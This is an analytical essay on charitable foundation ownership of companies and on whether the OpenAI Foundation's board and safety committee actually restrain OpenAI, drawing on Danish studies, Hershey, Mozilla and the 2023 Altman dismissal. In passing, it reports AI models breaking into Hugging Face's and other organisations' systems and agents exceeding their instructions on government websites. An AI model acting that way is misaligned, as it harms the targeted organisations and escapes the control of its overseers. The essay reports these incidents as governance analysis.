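A long-term owner may be able to promise workers security that a short-term investor would not honour. Schröder and Thomsen tested this using the financial crisis. From 2007 to 2010, foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs than similar companies, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. The result could reflect concern for employees, but it could also reflect self-interest, since a company that expects demand to recover saves money by keeping skilled people.

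The evidence on pay conflicts. Thomsen and Christa Børsting had earlier found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark paid higher wages and kept their employees longer. In the international sample, the foundation-owned companies had lower labour costs per employee, though they scored better on training and career development. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that people accept lower pay when they share an employer's values. But a company's average labour costs may also be lower because it employs more people in lower-paid jobs or countries.

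*Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany use more labour than similar firms. This could mean that foundations protect jobs, or that they own businesses that are harder to automate.

Researchers know less about research spending. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies from 0 to 1 on an index of long-term behaviour that covered investment (including research), staffing and finances. Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 and others 0.46. On the investment part, foundation-owned companies did no better than family firms. The index recorded only whether a company reported any research costs, not how much it spent, and few unlisted companies reported them.

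Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies spent more on buildings and equipment than other companies did, by about 1.1% of their assets a year. This finding doesn't show that Novo Nordisk's long commitment to GLP-1 drugs is typical of foundation-owned companies.

### Managerial distance

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen use "managerial distance" to mean how separate a foundation is from the company it owns. The distance is small when the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office of its own. It is greater when the foundation has its own directors and premises and controls several businesses. They argue that a more distant board acts as a "virtual owner", because it sees the company much as a profit-seeking outside owner would, and that it is less likely to adopt the managers' view of their own performance.

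In the 2018 paper, Hansmann and Thomsen score this distance with six yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. They applied the score to 110 Danish companies outside the financial sector, using data from 2003 to 2008. In every case, the foundation had more than half the votes. The table gives the companies' average return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of assets:

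| A company scores a point if | Return with the point | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| It has outside shareholders but no listed shares | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Its shares are listed | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Its foundation owns more than one company | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| It has a different address from its foundation | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Its foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose | 5.4% | 4.0% |

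The highest possible score is five, because a company cannot earn both the second and third points. Companies that scored zero had an average return of 3.3%, and those that scored five averaged 12.6%. Larger companies tend to score higher and earn more, so this gap overstates the effect of distance. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, a substantial difference when the average return was 5%.

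Profits could instead raise the score, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or help its foundation pay for a separate office. To check this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated scores for 1998 and found that they predicted profits in 2003–2008. Profits in 1998 did not predict later profits or a higher score. This supports their explanation, although they concede that a single year's profits may be misleading.

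They also found one way distance could improve results. With each extra point of distance, the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year were about 1.6 times higher, and the link was stronger when profits were low.

The finding disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time. This was a weak test, because few companies changed their arrangements in five years, but some other lasting difference between the companies could still explain their profits. Schröder and Thomsen's results also conflict with the idea that listing helps. In their international data, listed foundation-owned companies had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than similar unlisted ones.

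Returns also varied unevenly with board overlap. Companies had the highest average return, 9.4%, when their own directors and executives held some of the seats on the foundation's board but no more than a quarter, which means one person on a typical six-member board. The average was 3.5% with no overlap and 4.0% with complete overlap. One shared director may keep the foundation informed without dominating it. But when Hansmann and Thomsen tested all six parts of the score separately, board separation had no statistically reliable effect of its own.

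Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, or just over 80%, also sit on the company's board. In the Danish data, companies with this much overlap earned less than half as much on their assets as companies with a little overlap. If the explanation for this difference is right, OpenAI's Foundation is badly placed to judge the company's management.

Denmark's savings banks show the risk of overlapping boards more directly. A 1988 law let them become companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived until 2009. Some had failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and the foundations' directors were partly blamed for supervising them poorly. In 2011 the Danish parliament dropped the requirement for overlapping boards.

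A more independent board would not necessarily restrain OpenAI. Hansmann and Thomsen measured how a foundation board's distance from its company affects profit, and they expect a more distant board to pay closer attention to profit. In 2025, for example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the company's directors over weak sales. Independent directors at OpenAI's Foundation would be freer to challenge the company, but they might do so for safety or for returns, depending on who they were and what they believed their duty was.

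### The dispute over sustainability scores

In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, Schroeder and Thomsen used environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from three rating firms to study listed companies in 28 countries from 2003 to 2020. In this early version of the study, foundation-owned companies scored higher than similar family firms and no worse than similar investor-owned ones. Their scores also held up better after the 2008 crisis.

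The comparison with investor-owned companies matters most. If a charitable owner makes a company more responsible, the company should do better than one whose owners mainly want a return, so equal performance is only weak support for that idea. The pair published a later version in the Journal of Corporate Finance in 2025, and now describe foundation-owned companies as having higher environmental and social performance. Because fewer companies have ESG ratings than financial accounts, that version included foundations with as little as 10% of the votes, some of which may have had little real control.

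Colin Mayer gives a reason to expect higher scores. He argues that a company should exist to solve people's problems and make its profits by doing so. An owner committed for the long term can keep informal promises to workers and suppliers even when breaking them would be profitable. A foundation is a good example of such an owner because its charter binds it to a purpose.

Thomsen largely agrees with Mayer and has some evidence. He and Schröder found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to publish a purpose beyond profit, especially if the foundation was charitable. Novo Nordisk is their example. But publishing a purpose takes almost no effort. Many drug companies without a charitable owner could truthfully say they want to defeat disease, since they make money by treating it.

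Eldar and Ørberg reply that high ESG scores do not show that a business has a social purpose. A company may cut energy use to save money, or improve working conditions to attract better staff, and score well for either.

To make the point, they compare IKEA with the American retailer Target, and Carlsberg with Heineken. Comparing direct competitors is sensible, because if a retailer without a foundation owner has environmental policies like IKEA's, IKEA's owner is probably not the reason for them. But two pairs of companies are too few to show what happens on average. Heineken is also a questionable comparison, since Hansmann and Thomsen count it as foundation-owned.

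Eldar and Ørberg have the better argument about purpose, because an ESG score combines many policies without showing why a company adopted any of them. Thomsen's findings can still matter, since workers and neighbours benefit from better treatment whatever the owner's motive. If foundations do raise standards above those of family firms, that is worthwhile even when it is also profitable. But it counts as restraint only if the company gives something up, and Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable than their peers.

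### Companies missing from the samples

Founders choose which companies to leave to a foundation, and few would choose a failing one. Foundation-owned companies may therefore do well because they were good companies to begin with. Thomsen and colleagues accept that some founders probably chose a foundation because their companies were already run for the long term.

Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their study had owned their companies for 44 years on average. A founder could hardly have predicted profits that far ahead, and competition should have eliminated any early advantage. They also found stronger results among companies that foundations had owned for more than 45 years than among those owned for less time.

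That reply addresses the founder's choice but not later failures and sales. Suppose 100 foundations each receive a company of average quality. Over the next 50 years, 40 of the companies fail or are sold, most of them the weaker ones. The remaining 60 will look better than average even if their foundations improved none of them. We would therefore expect strong results among the oldest foundations if the weak ones had dropped out.

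A foundation can also leave the sample by selling a successful company. The Wellcome Trust owned a drug company for half a century, but a list of today's foundation-owned companies would not include that company. The list would also omit businesses that American foundations had to sell after 1969.

The companies in these studies are mostly mature. In the international sample, foundation-owned companies averaged 68 years old and the others 51. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from earnings. OpenAI is young and relies on investors' money, so an average based on old manufacturers with little debt is a poor guide to how OpenAI's owner will behave.

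None of these studies measures restraint, because company accounts show profits, debts and staff numbers but not the reasons for a board's decision. A foundation might stop one harmful product without any visible effect on its company's profits. But if foundations regularly made their companies give up large profits, those companies should earn less than their peers unless better management made up the difference, and they do not earn less. Giving up large profits for the sake of restraint is therefore probably uncommon among large commercial companies. The averages are much weaker evidence about the socially oriented model. Mozilla, for instance, has no listed shares and could not have appeared in the international comparison with other owners.

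## Has the OpenAI Foundation restrained OpenAI so far?

OpenAI's charity has probably restrained the company at least twice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. There is no equally direct evidence that the owners of Mozilla, Novo Nordisk or Hershey ever held their companies back for the charity's purpose. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, or what OpenAI lost as a result.

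The charity had made a much bolder attempt to use its power in November 2023, and it failed within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

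The four directors had the legal right to do this because they were a majority of the board, and neither employees nor investors had a vote. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

But the board could not make anyone stay. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team and was ready to take their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft could have continued much of the work with them, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology.

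Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the employees' shares would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

Employees also had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many trusted Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety, signed because she feared what would happen without him, according to Sarkari Forms.

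Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever had by then said he regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the employees' letter. D'Angelo stayed, and he is the only current Foundation director who voted to dismiss Altman. Bret Taylor became the board's chair, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following year.

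### Why the board acted

The directors who dismissed Altman said they could not trust him. In a 2024 interview, Toner said he had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever later testified he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

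The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the firm also blamed a breakdown of trust. But it found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. It criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only this summary, and the board that commissioned the investigation had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, so the summary is not neutral evidence.

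Both accounts describe a loss of trust but differ on whether it was related to the mission. A board that supervises safety relies on what the chief executive tells it, so dismissing one it thinks is dishonest can serve the mission even if no particular product is dangerous. But an ordinary company's board might also dismiss a chief executive it didn't trust.

The directors' dismissal of Altman did not restrain OpenAI, whatever their motive, because the company neither gave up money nor changed course. Altman returned as chief executive, and the directors who had challenged him lost their seats. The bylaws of October 2025 have since made him harder to dismiss.

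### The trial and the two delays

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men from their posts and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. On May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. The verdict did not change the Foundation's powers or settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

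The trial produced the best evidence so far of how the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

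Kolter's testimony leaves the timing of the requests unclear. He was describing the committee's record from 2024 to May 2026, so one or both requests may have come before the Foundation took its present form in October 2025. One may have concerned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that OpenAI postponed in July 2025. Altman said at the time that the model needed more safety tests. No link between the delay and the committee is publicly known, and postponing a model that OpenAI planned to give away would have cost it little revenue.

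The two formal requests appear to meet all the conditions for restraint. A committee of the charity's board acted, the company released models later than planned, and the committee's job is to protect safety. Kolter spoke of requests, not orders, but the committee had the power to halt a release if OpenAI refused.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, an owner interested only in long-run profit might also have delayed a model for more tests, because a dangerous release could lead to lawsuits or drive customers away. Second, the lack of pushback could mean either that managers accept the committee's authority or that the delays were too short to be worth a fight. Holding back a finished flagship model for three months while rivals took customers would be a real sacrifice, but a week's delay to fix a known fault would be routine at many companies.

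Kolter testified under oath, but at a trial where OpenAI was accused of abandoning its mission, and evidence that the committee was active helped OpenAI's case. His account is still credible because it was specific and OpenAI's own records could have contradicted it.

In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns covered the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential ones. These could include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. The committee had four members at the time, and the other three also sat on the company's board.

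### The release of Astra

The committee's most important known test was Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in early September 2026. In August, OpenAI had said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop and release.

OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the framework did not yet say what safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and prepared to release it without making that update. OpenAI did list precautions, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, but the critics complain that it was improvising these instead of meeting a standard set in advance.

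The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that carried a TechCrunch report, so it presumably allowed Astra's release. It may have demanded more tests or safeguards first, and such demands caused some of the delays Kolter described. But any conditions it imposed on Astra are not public.

Not For Private Gain also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It calls the document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements. Both descriptions can be true, but California can fine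 OpenAI up to $1 million each time it breaks the newer framework, and that framework doesn't include the promise to stop development. The committee could make up for this by insisting on the stricter rules itself.

### What the committee knew about the July incident

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the July 2026 incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

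The committee's role in the preceding weeks is unknown. Some employees had noticed warning signs as early as May, and OpenAI paused and then resumed some tests in early July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

Either the committee knew and apparently let the testing continue, or it didn't know and its information rights failed when it needed them. Kolter is entitled to any safety information the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help him if managers keep a problem from the directors too, or don't recognise how serious it is.

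Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 11, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety. Silence during an investigation is normal, and part-time directors cannot expect to hear about every odd test result. Models from Anthropic and Meta, companies that no charity controls, also got into other organisations' systems, so the incident does not show that charitable ownership made OpenAI less safe than its rivals. But it happened in the area where the Foundation is supposed to have the most authority.

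### Who ordered the training pauses?

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some AI training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra.

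The August pause therefore followed from the company's own rules. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal company body, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. No order from the Foundation's committee is publicly known.

OpenAI did give something up, because its new safety measures increase the computing it needs during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For a model that would otherwise take $1 billion of computing to develop, that adds $200 million. But the pause was partial, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping work altogether, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

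OpenAI announced another pause in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to the Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

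OpenAI presented this pause, too, as the company's own decision. Earlier that month, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

On the public evidence, managers ordered both pauses. They may have acted out of concern for safety, but the company also had commercial reasons. It was preparing for a stock market listing, and another serious incident could have brought tougher regulation or frightened investors. It was also short of computing power. In September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were straining its capacity. Chips that are not training a new model can often serve customers, so a pause may have hurt OpenAI's business less than it appears.

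The committee could have influenced the pauses without ordering them. Managers know that it can block a release, which gives them a reason to fix problems early. It is unclear whether the committee's powers extend to training.

The overlap between the boards makes it even harder to separate the owner from the company. Altman is a director of the Foundation as well as OpenAI's chief executive. If the company's board approved the September pause, at least nine of the Foundation's 11 directors had a chance to consider it, but as directors of the company. OpenAI could fairly argue that its structure is meant to work this way, because its certificate requires those directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. On that view, the Foundation does not need to intervene if the company's board does its job. The weakness is that if nine directors misjudge a risk at the company,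 the board that is supposed to correct them is mostly made up of the same nine people.

### Compliance with the attorneys general's conditions

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation, he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of these commitments in September 2026. It rated five as compliant, eight as "presumed compliant" because nothing public suggested a breach, one as partially compliant and three as potentially noncompliant. It could not yet judge the remaining three.

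The campaign opposed much of the restructuring, so its doubts are unsurprising, though it did credit OpenAI with complying on the committee's power to delay models. The larger problem is that outsiders can check very little. For example, nobody outside OpenAI and the two attorneys general's offices knows whether the required meetings with those offices take place.

Some of the open questions now have answers:

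| | September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second director who serves only the Foundation | Not yet appointed when the review was written | Paul Christiano, appointed September 9 |
| First annual report on the mission | Not yet published | No publicly known report |
| Foundation staff who oversee the company | None publicly known | None publicly known, though the Foundation has hired more people |
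| Foundation chief executive | None | None publicly known |

Christiano joined the board about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing fits that suspicion, but Christiano was a strange choice if OpenAI only wanted to reassure the public. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements, and left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research group on AI safety. When he joined the board, he wrote that there was a significant risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

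His arrival matters most on the Safety and Security Committee. If nobody has left, the committee has five members, so he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. He joined about a week after Astra's release, so future flagship models will be a better test of the current committee.

OpenAI Group's first public report on its progress towards the mission looks late. The attorneys general required a report at least once a year, and the first anniversary of the recapitalisation passed on October 28. OpenAI might argue that an annual report can come out after the year it covers. Not For Private Gain has called for the report to explain when the committee delayed models, what it knew before the July incident and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Without that information, the public will still have to rely on a few sentences of testimony from a lawsuit about another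 matter.

### A supervisor with few staff

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalisation. Its best-known appointees run grant programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the one on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads the one on life sciences. Slashdot reports that the Foundation has since hired more people, but there is no public sign that any of them check the company's safety decisions. The attorneys general did not require the Foundation to have a chief executive, but Not For Private Gain says the lack of one weakens its oversight of the company.

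At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company does AI research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as evidence that he does not see the Foundation as a supervisor. That may be unfair, since he had been asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers. The Foundation also presents itself to the public mainly through its grants, although its power over the company is at least as important.

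A committee of part-time directors needs at least a few experts of its own to tell it which questions to ask. OpenAI can reasonably reply that hiring a second group to repeat the company's safety tests would be expensive. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at the company work on safety, and the Foundation can require the company to lend it staff free of charge. But those staff would be checking the work of their own managers.

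OpenAI has also dissolved four safety teams in about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Kolter testified about two of the earlier closures and said other teams had taken on some of the research. Each reorganisation makes it harder for a small committee to know who is responsible for what, even when it is not a retreat from safety.

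### The directors' other interests

According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten board members in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major OpenAI customer.

Some directors also have money in OpenAI's suppliers. About two months after OpenAI signed the memorandum, it agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. If the Foundation slowed OpenAI down, the company might buy fewer chips and less electricity, and directors with stakes in those suppliers could lose money. The non-distribution constraint does not prevent this conflict of interest, because the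 directors' gains would come from the suppliers and not from the charity.

The agreements with the attorneys general require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide which outside interests would compromise a director's judgement. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so OpenAI meets the requirement if business ties do not count as compromising. Because of these ties, the directors best placed to restrain OpenAI often have more than one reason not to. But the ties do not prove that anyone has put private interests first, and customers may want OpenAI's models to be safe and reliable.

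### California's investigation

The attorneys general are the main outside check. Besides the investigation that Aguilar and Bracy reported in July, the California attorney general's office announced in September that it was looking into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Neither inquiry has a publicly known outcome.

Other officials have since become involved. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. A House of Representatives committee is examining Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the stock market regulator to scrutinise them before OpenAI goes public.

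Most of these inquiries concern the company or Altman personally. California's attorney general's office can also examine the Foundation itself, and could ask for the committee's minutes and its letters to managers. Those would probably show which two models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether anyone had warned it before July.

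## Which of these companies is OpenAI most like?

OpenAI's ownership is most like Novo Nordisk's or Hershey's, since at all three a charity with about a quarter of the equity chooses the directors. Its purpose is more like Mozilla's, because the business itself is supposed to serve the mission. None of the other companies in the table combines outside investors with a mission of that kind.

| Company | Owner's votes | Owner's equity | Outside investors | Directors on both boards | Does the business itself carry the mission? | Who supervises the owner |
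|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sole power to appoint directors | 26% at closing | Microsoft, employees and others | 9 of the Foundation's 11 | Yes, under its certificate | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Mozilla | 100% | 100% | None | At least 1 of the Foundation's 6 | Yes | California's attorney general |
| Novo Nordisk | 77% | 28% | Yes, listed | At least the chair | No, beyond a general promise to act responsibly | Danish foundation authority |
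| Hershey | About 80% | 28% | Yes, listed | Some | No | Pennsylvania's attorney general and a local court |
| Wellcome in early 1992 | 73.6% | 73.6% | Yes, listed | Unclear | No | Charity Commission and High Court |
| Carlsberg | 76% | 29% | Yes, listed | 2 | No | Danish foundation authority |

The OpenAI Foundation has no percentage in the votes column because its power comes from the Class N shares. This power is easy to confuse with its equity stake. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring, but 74% is the other shareholders' share of the equity.

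### Has OpenAI become an income-generating company?

Eldar and Ørberg wrote their study before the restructuring took effect, so they classified the old OpenAI as socially oriented. In a note, they added that the new structure appears to move it towards the income-generating model. Investors' profits are no longer capped, and the Foundation holds an ordinary equity stake and plans to spend its share of the profits on health research and AI resilience.

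They argued more firmly in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenAI "now functions primarily as an income-generating for-profit", and that its Foundation resembles the owners of Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg. OpenAI's old caps on investors' returns reflected the idea that profits should go back into the business, because the business was the charitable work. Now the charity and the investors both gain when the company makes more money and pays it out.

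This could change how directors justify a controversial contract. Suppose a contract with the Pentagon led to $1 billion in dividends. The Foundation would receive about $260 million, and the directors could present the contract as a way to pay for medical research. Eldar and Ørberg contrast OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI company where a trust chooses some of the directors. The trust does not collect profits for charitable work, so Anthropic cannot defend a contract in the same way.

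Eldar and Ørberg are right about the incentive, but OpenAI is still socially oriented by their own test. They say that a socially oriented company's charter typically names a social mission, and they list the company's own mission as "None" for Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg. OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, as Delaware's attorney general required (Delaware News, 2025).

Eldar and Ørberg also write that few clear legal rules govern how OpenAI's charity must balance safe development against income. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), though, the company's directors may not balance the two on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. But if OpenAI treats a Pentagon contract as an ordinary commercial matter, Eldar and Ørberg's argument applies in full.

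OpenAI is therefore a mixture of the two models, socially oriented in decisions about safety and closer to income-generating in its other decisions. Eldar and Ørberg put the online bookseller Better World Books, the British inspection company Lloyd's Register and Patagonia in both categories.

The Foundation has also behaved only partly like the owners of Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Carlsberg. Its best-known early appointments were people to run grant programmes, which the owner of an income-generating company would need. But its Safety and Security Committee has twice asked for models to be delayed, and there is no known equivalent at the other three companies.

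In one respect, Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas are closer to OpenAI than any company in the table, because their foundations own them partly to promote safety. Both certify ships and energy equipment, sometimes to higher standards than the law requires. But a certificate is worth paying for only if people trust it, so safety and profit usually go together for them. At OpenAI, more careful checks can delay the product that customers pay for.

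Anthropic's trust has weaker legal powers than OpenAI's charity. It can appoint a majority of the directors, but not all of them. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed in November 2026. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers, whereas OpenAI's shareholders cannot weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. Eldar and Ørberg think Anthropic has kept a stronger focus on its mission than OpenAI, but they give no evidence that the trust, rather than the managers, decided how the company dealt with the Pentagon.

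### How far the comparison with Hershey goes

Kurie thinks OpenAI's structure is closest to that of the industrial foundations of northern Europe, but he also calls Hershey a clear precedent. At both Hershey and OpenAI, the charity keeps control only as long as its own leaders want to keep it.

He also compares Hershey's crisis in 2002, when its trustees tried to give up control of the company, with OpenAI's in 2023, when its board tried to use its control by removing Altman. Both had to back down. The comparison is loose because a court and an elected official stopped Hershey's trustees, while employees and Microsoft brought Altman back without any known help from the government.

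The restructuring is a better match. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI's charity to keep the control it had planned to give up, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general had done at Hershey. In both cases, officials preserved a charity's power over a company, which is different from requiring the charity to use it. California and Delaware went further than Pennsylvania by also obtaining the safety rule.

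Kurie's main lesson from Hershey is that the state needs public pressure to act. In OpenAI's case, that pressure comes largely from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian foundations, trade unions and nonprofits. The coalition cannot compel anyone to act, but Kurie thinks it can make inaction politically damaging.

But the public is very different in the two cases. Hershey is a town of about 14,000 people, and in 2002 about 6,200 people worked for the company there. These residents and workers knew what they might lose, and they could vote in Pennsylvania. The people whom an unsafe AI model might harm live all over the world, and most cannot vote in California. Pennsylvania also intervened partly because a buyer might move Hershey's jobs away. In California, according to Kurie, the risk of a company leaving gave officials a reason to be lenient, because OpenAI hinted that it might leave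 if the state supervised it too heavily.

Kurie also warns that a mission to benefit "all of humanity" can justify almost any decision. His example is the Foundation's programme on AI resilience, which deals partly with risks that OpenAI's own models create. The grants may protect the public, make OpenAI's products easier to sell, or both. Hershey's deed names one school, so it is much easier to tell whether the trustees are following it.

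Hershey's trustees could say that the children working in cocoa production fell outside their trust's mission. OpenAI's mission is too broad for its directors to say the same about people harmed by its models.

The Financial Times article that Jones discusses uses Hershey to warn investors about attorneys general. Hershey's shareholders lost the extra money a buyer would have paid. That loss is less of a risk for OpenAI's investors, since few companies could afford to buy OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation it hopes to reach, and buying its ordinary shares would not give a bidder control of the board. An attorney general would be more likely to cost them money by pressing the Foundation to delay a product.

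Jones thinks shareholders would have no good complaint if the charity gave up profit for the public's benefit, because they chose to buy shares in a public benefit corporation. He worries more about a charity letting its company pursue profit at the public's expense. The attorneys general kept powers to stop this under state law and their agreements with OpenAI, but Jones describes the use of those powers as theoretical.

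Some charity leaders in California prefer to compare OpenAI with the state's health insurers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how nonprofit insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, after setting aside their charitable assets for the public. The money went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, which were separate from the companies and had their own leaders. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complains that OpenAI's charity and company are tied together "at the ankles".

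Bell's criticism of the shared leadership is fair. But the health foundations existed to give money away, not to hold an insurer to a mission. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would have separated the charity from the company in a similar way, leaving the charity with little say over AI safety. An independent board that kept the Class N shares would address Bell's objection without giving up control.

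### Are outside investors the main threat?

Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law focuses too much on charities' donors and founders, and too little on outside investors in the companies that charities control. An investor can influence the charity by making large donations to it. An investor can also gain power without votes by supplying money that the company cannot do without.

They illustrate the difference with Elon Musk, who donated to OpenAI's nonprofit. As a donor, he had good reason to want the charity to pursue its mission, and his expertise might have helped its board. If he had also invested in the for-profit company, he would have had a reason to steer the charity towards profit.

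Eldar and Ørberg conclude that even a board with no ties to investors may be unable to keep a company to its purpose. They cite Altman's return in 2023, with Microsoft's backing, as their main evidence that dependence on investors can override a board's control.

Mozilla shows that investors are not the only constraint on a foundation-owned company's mission. It has no outside investors, but dependence on Google, a customer, has limited the Mozilla Foundation's choices without ending its mission. Eldar and Ørberg's example of success without investors is Greyston Bakery, which has kept its open hiring policy but needs far less capital than a browser maker or an AI company.

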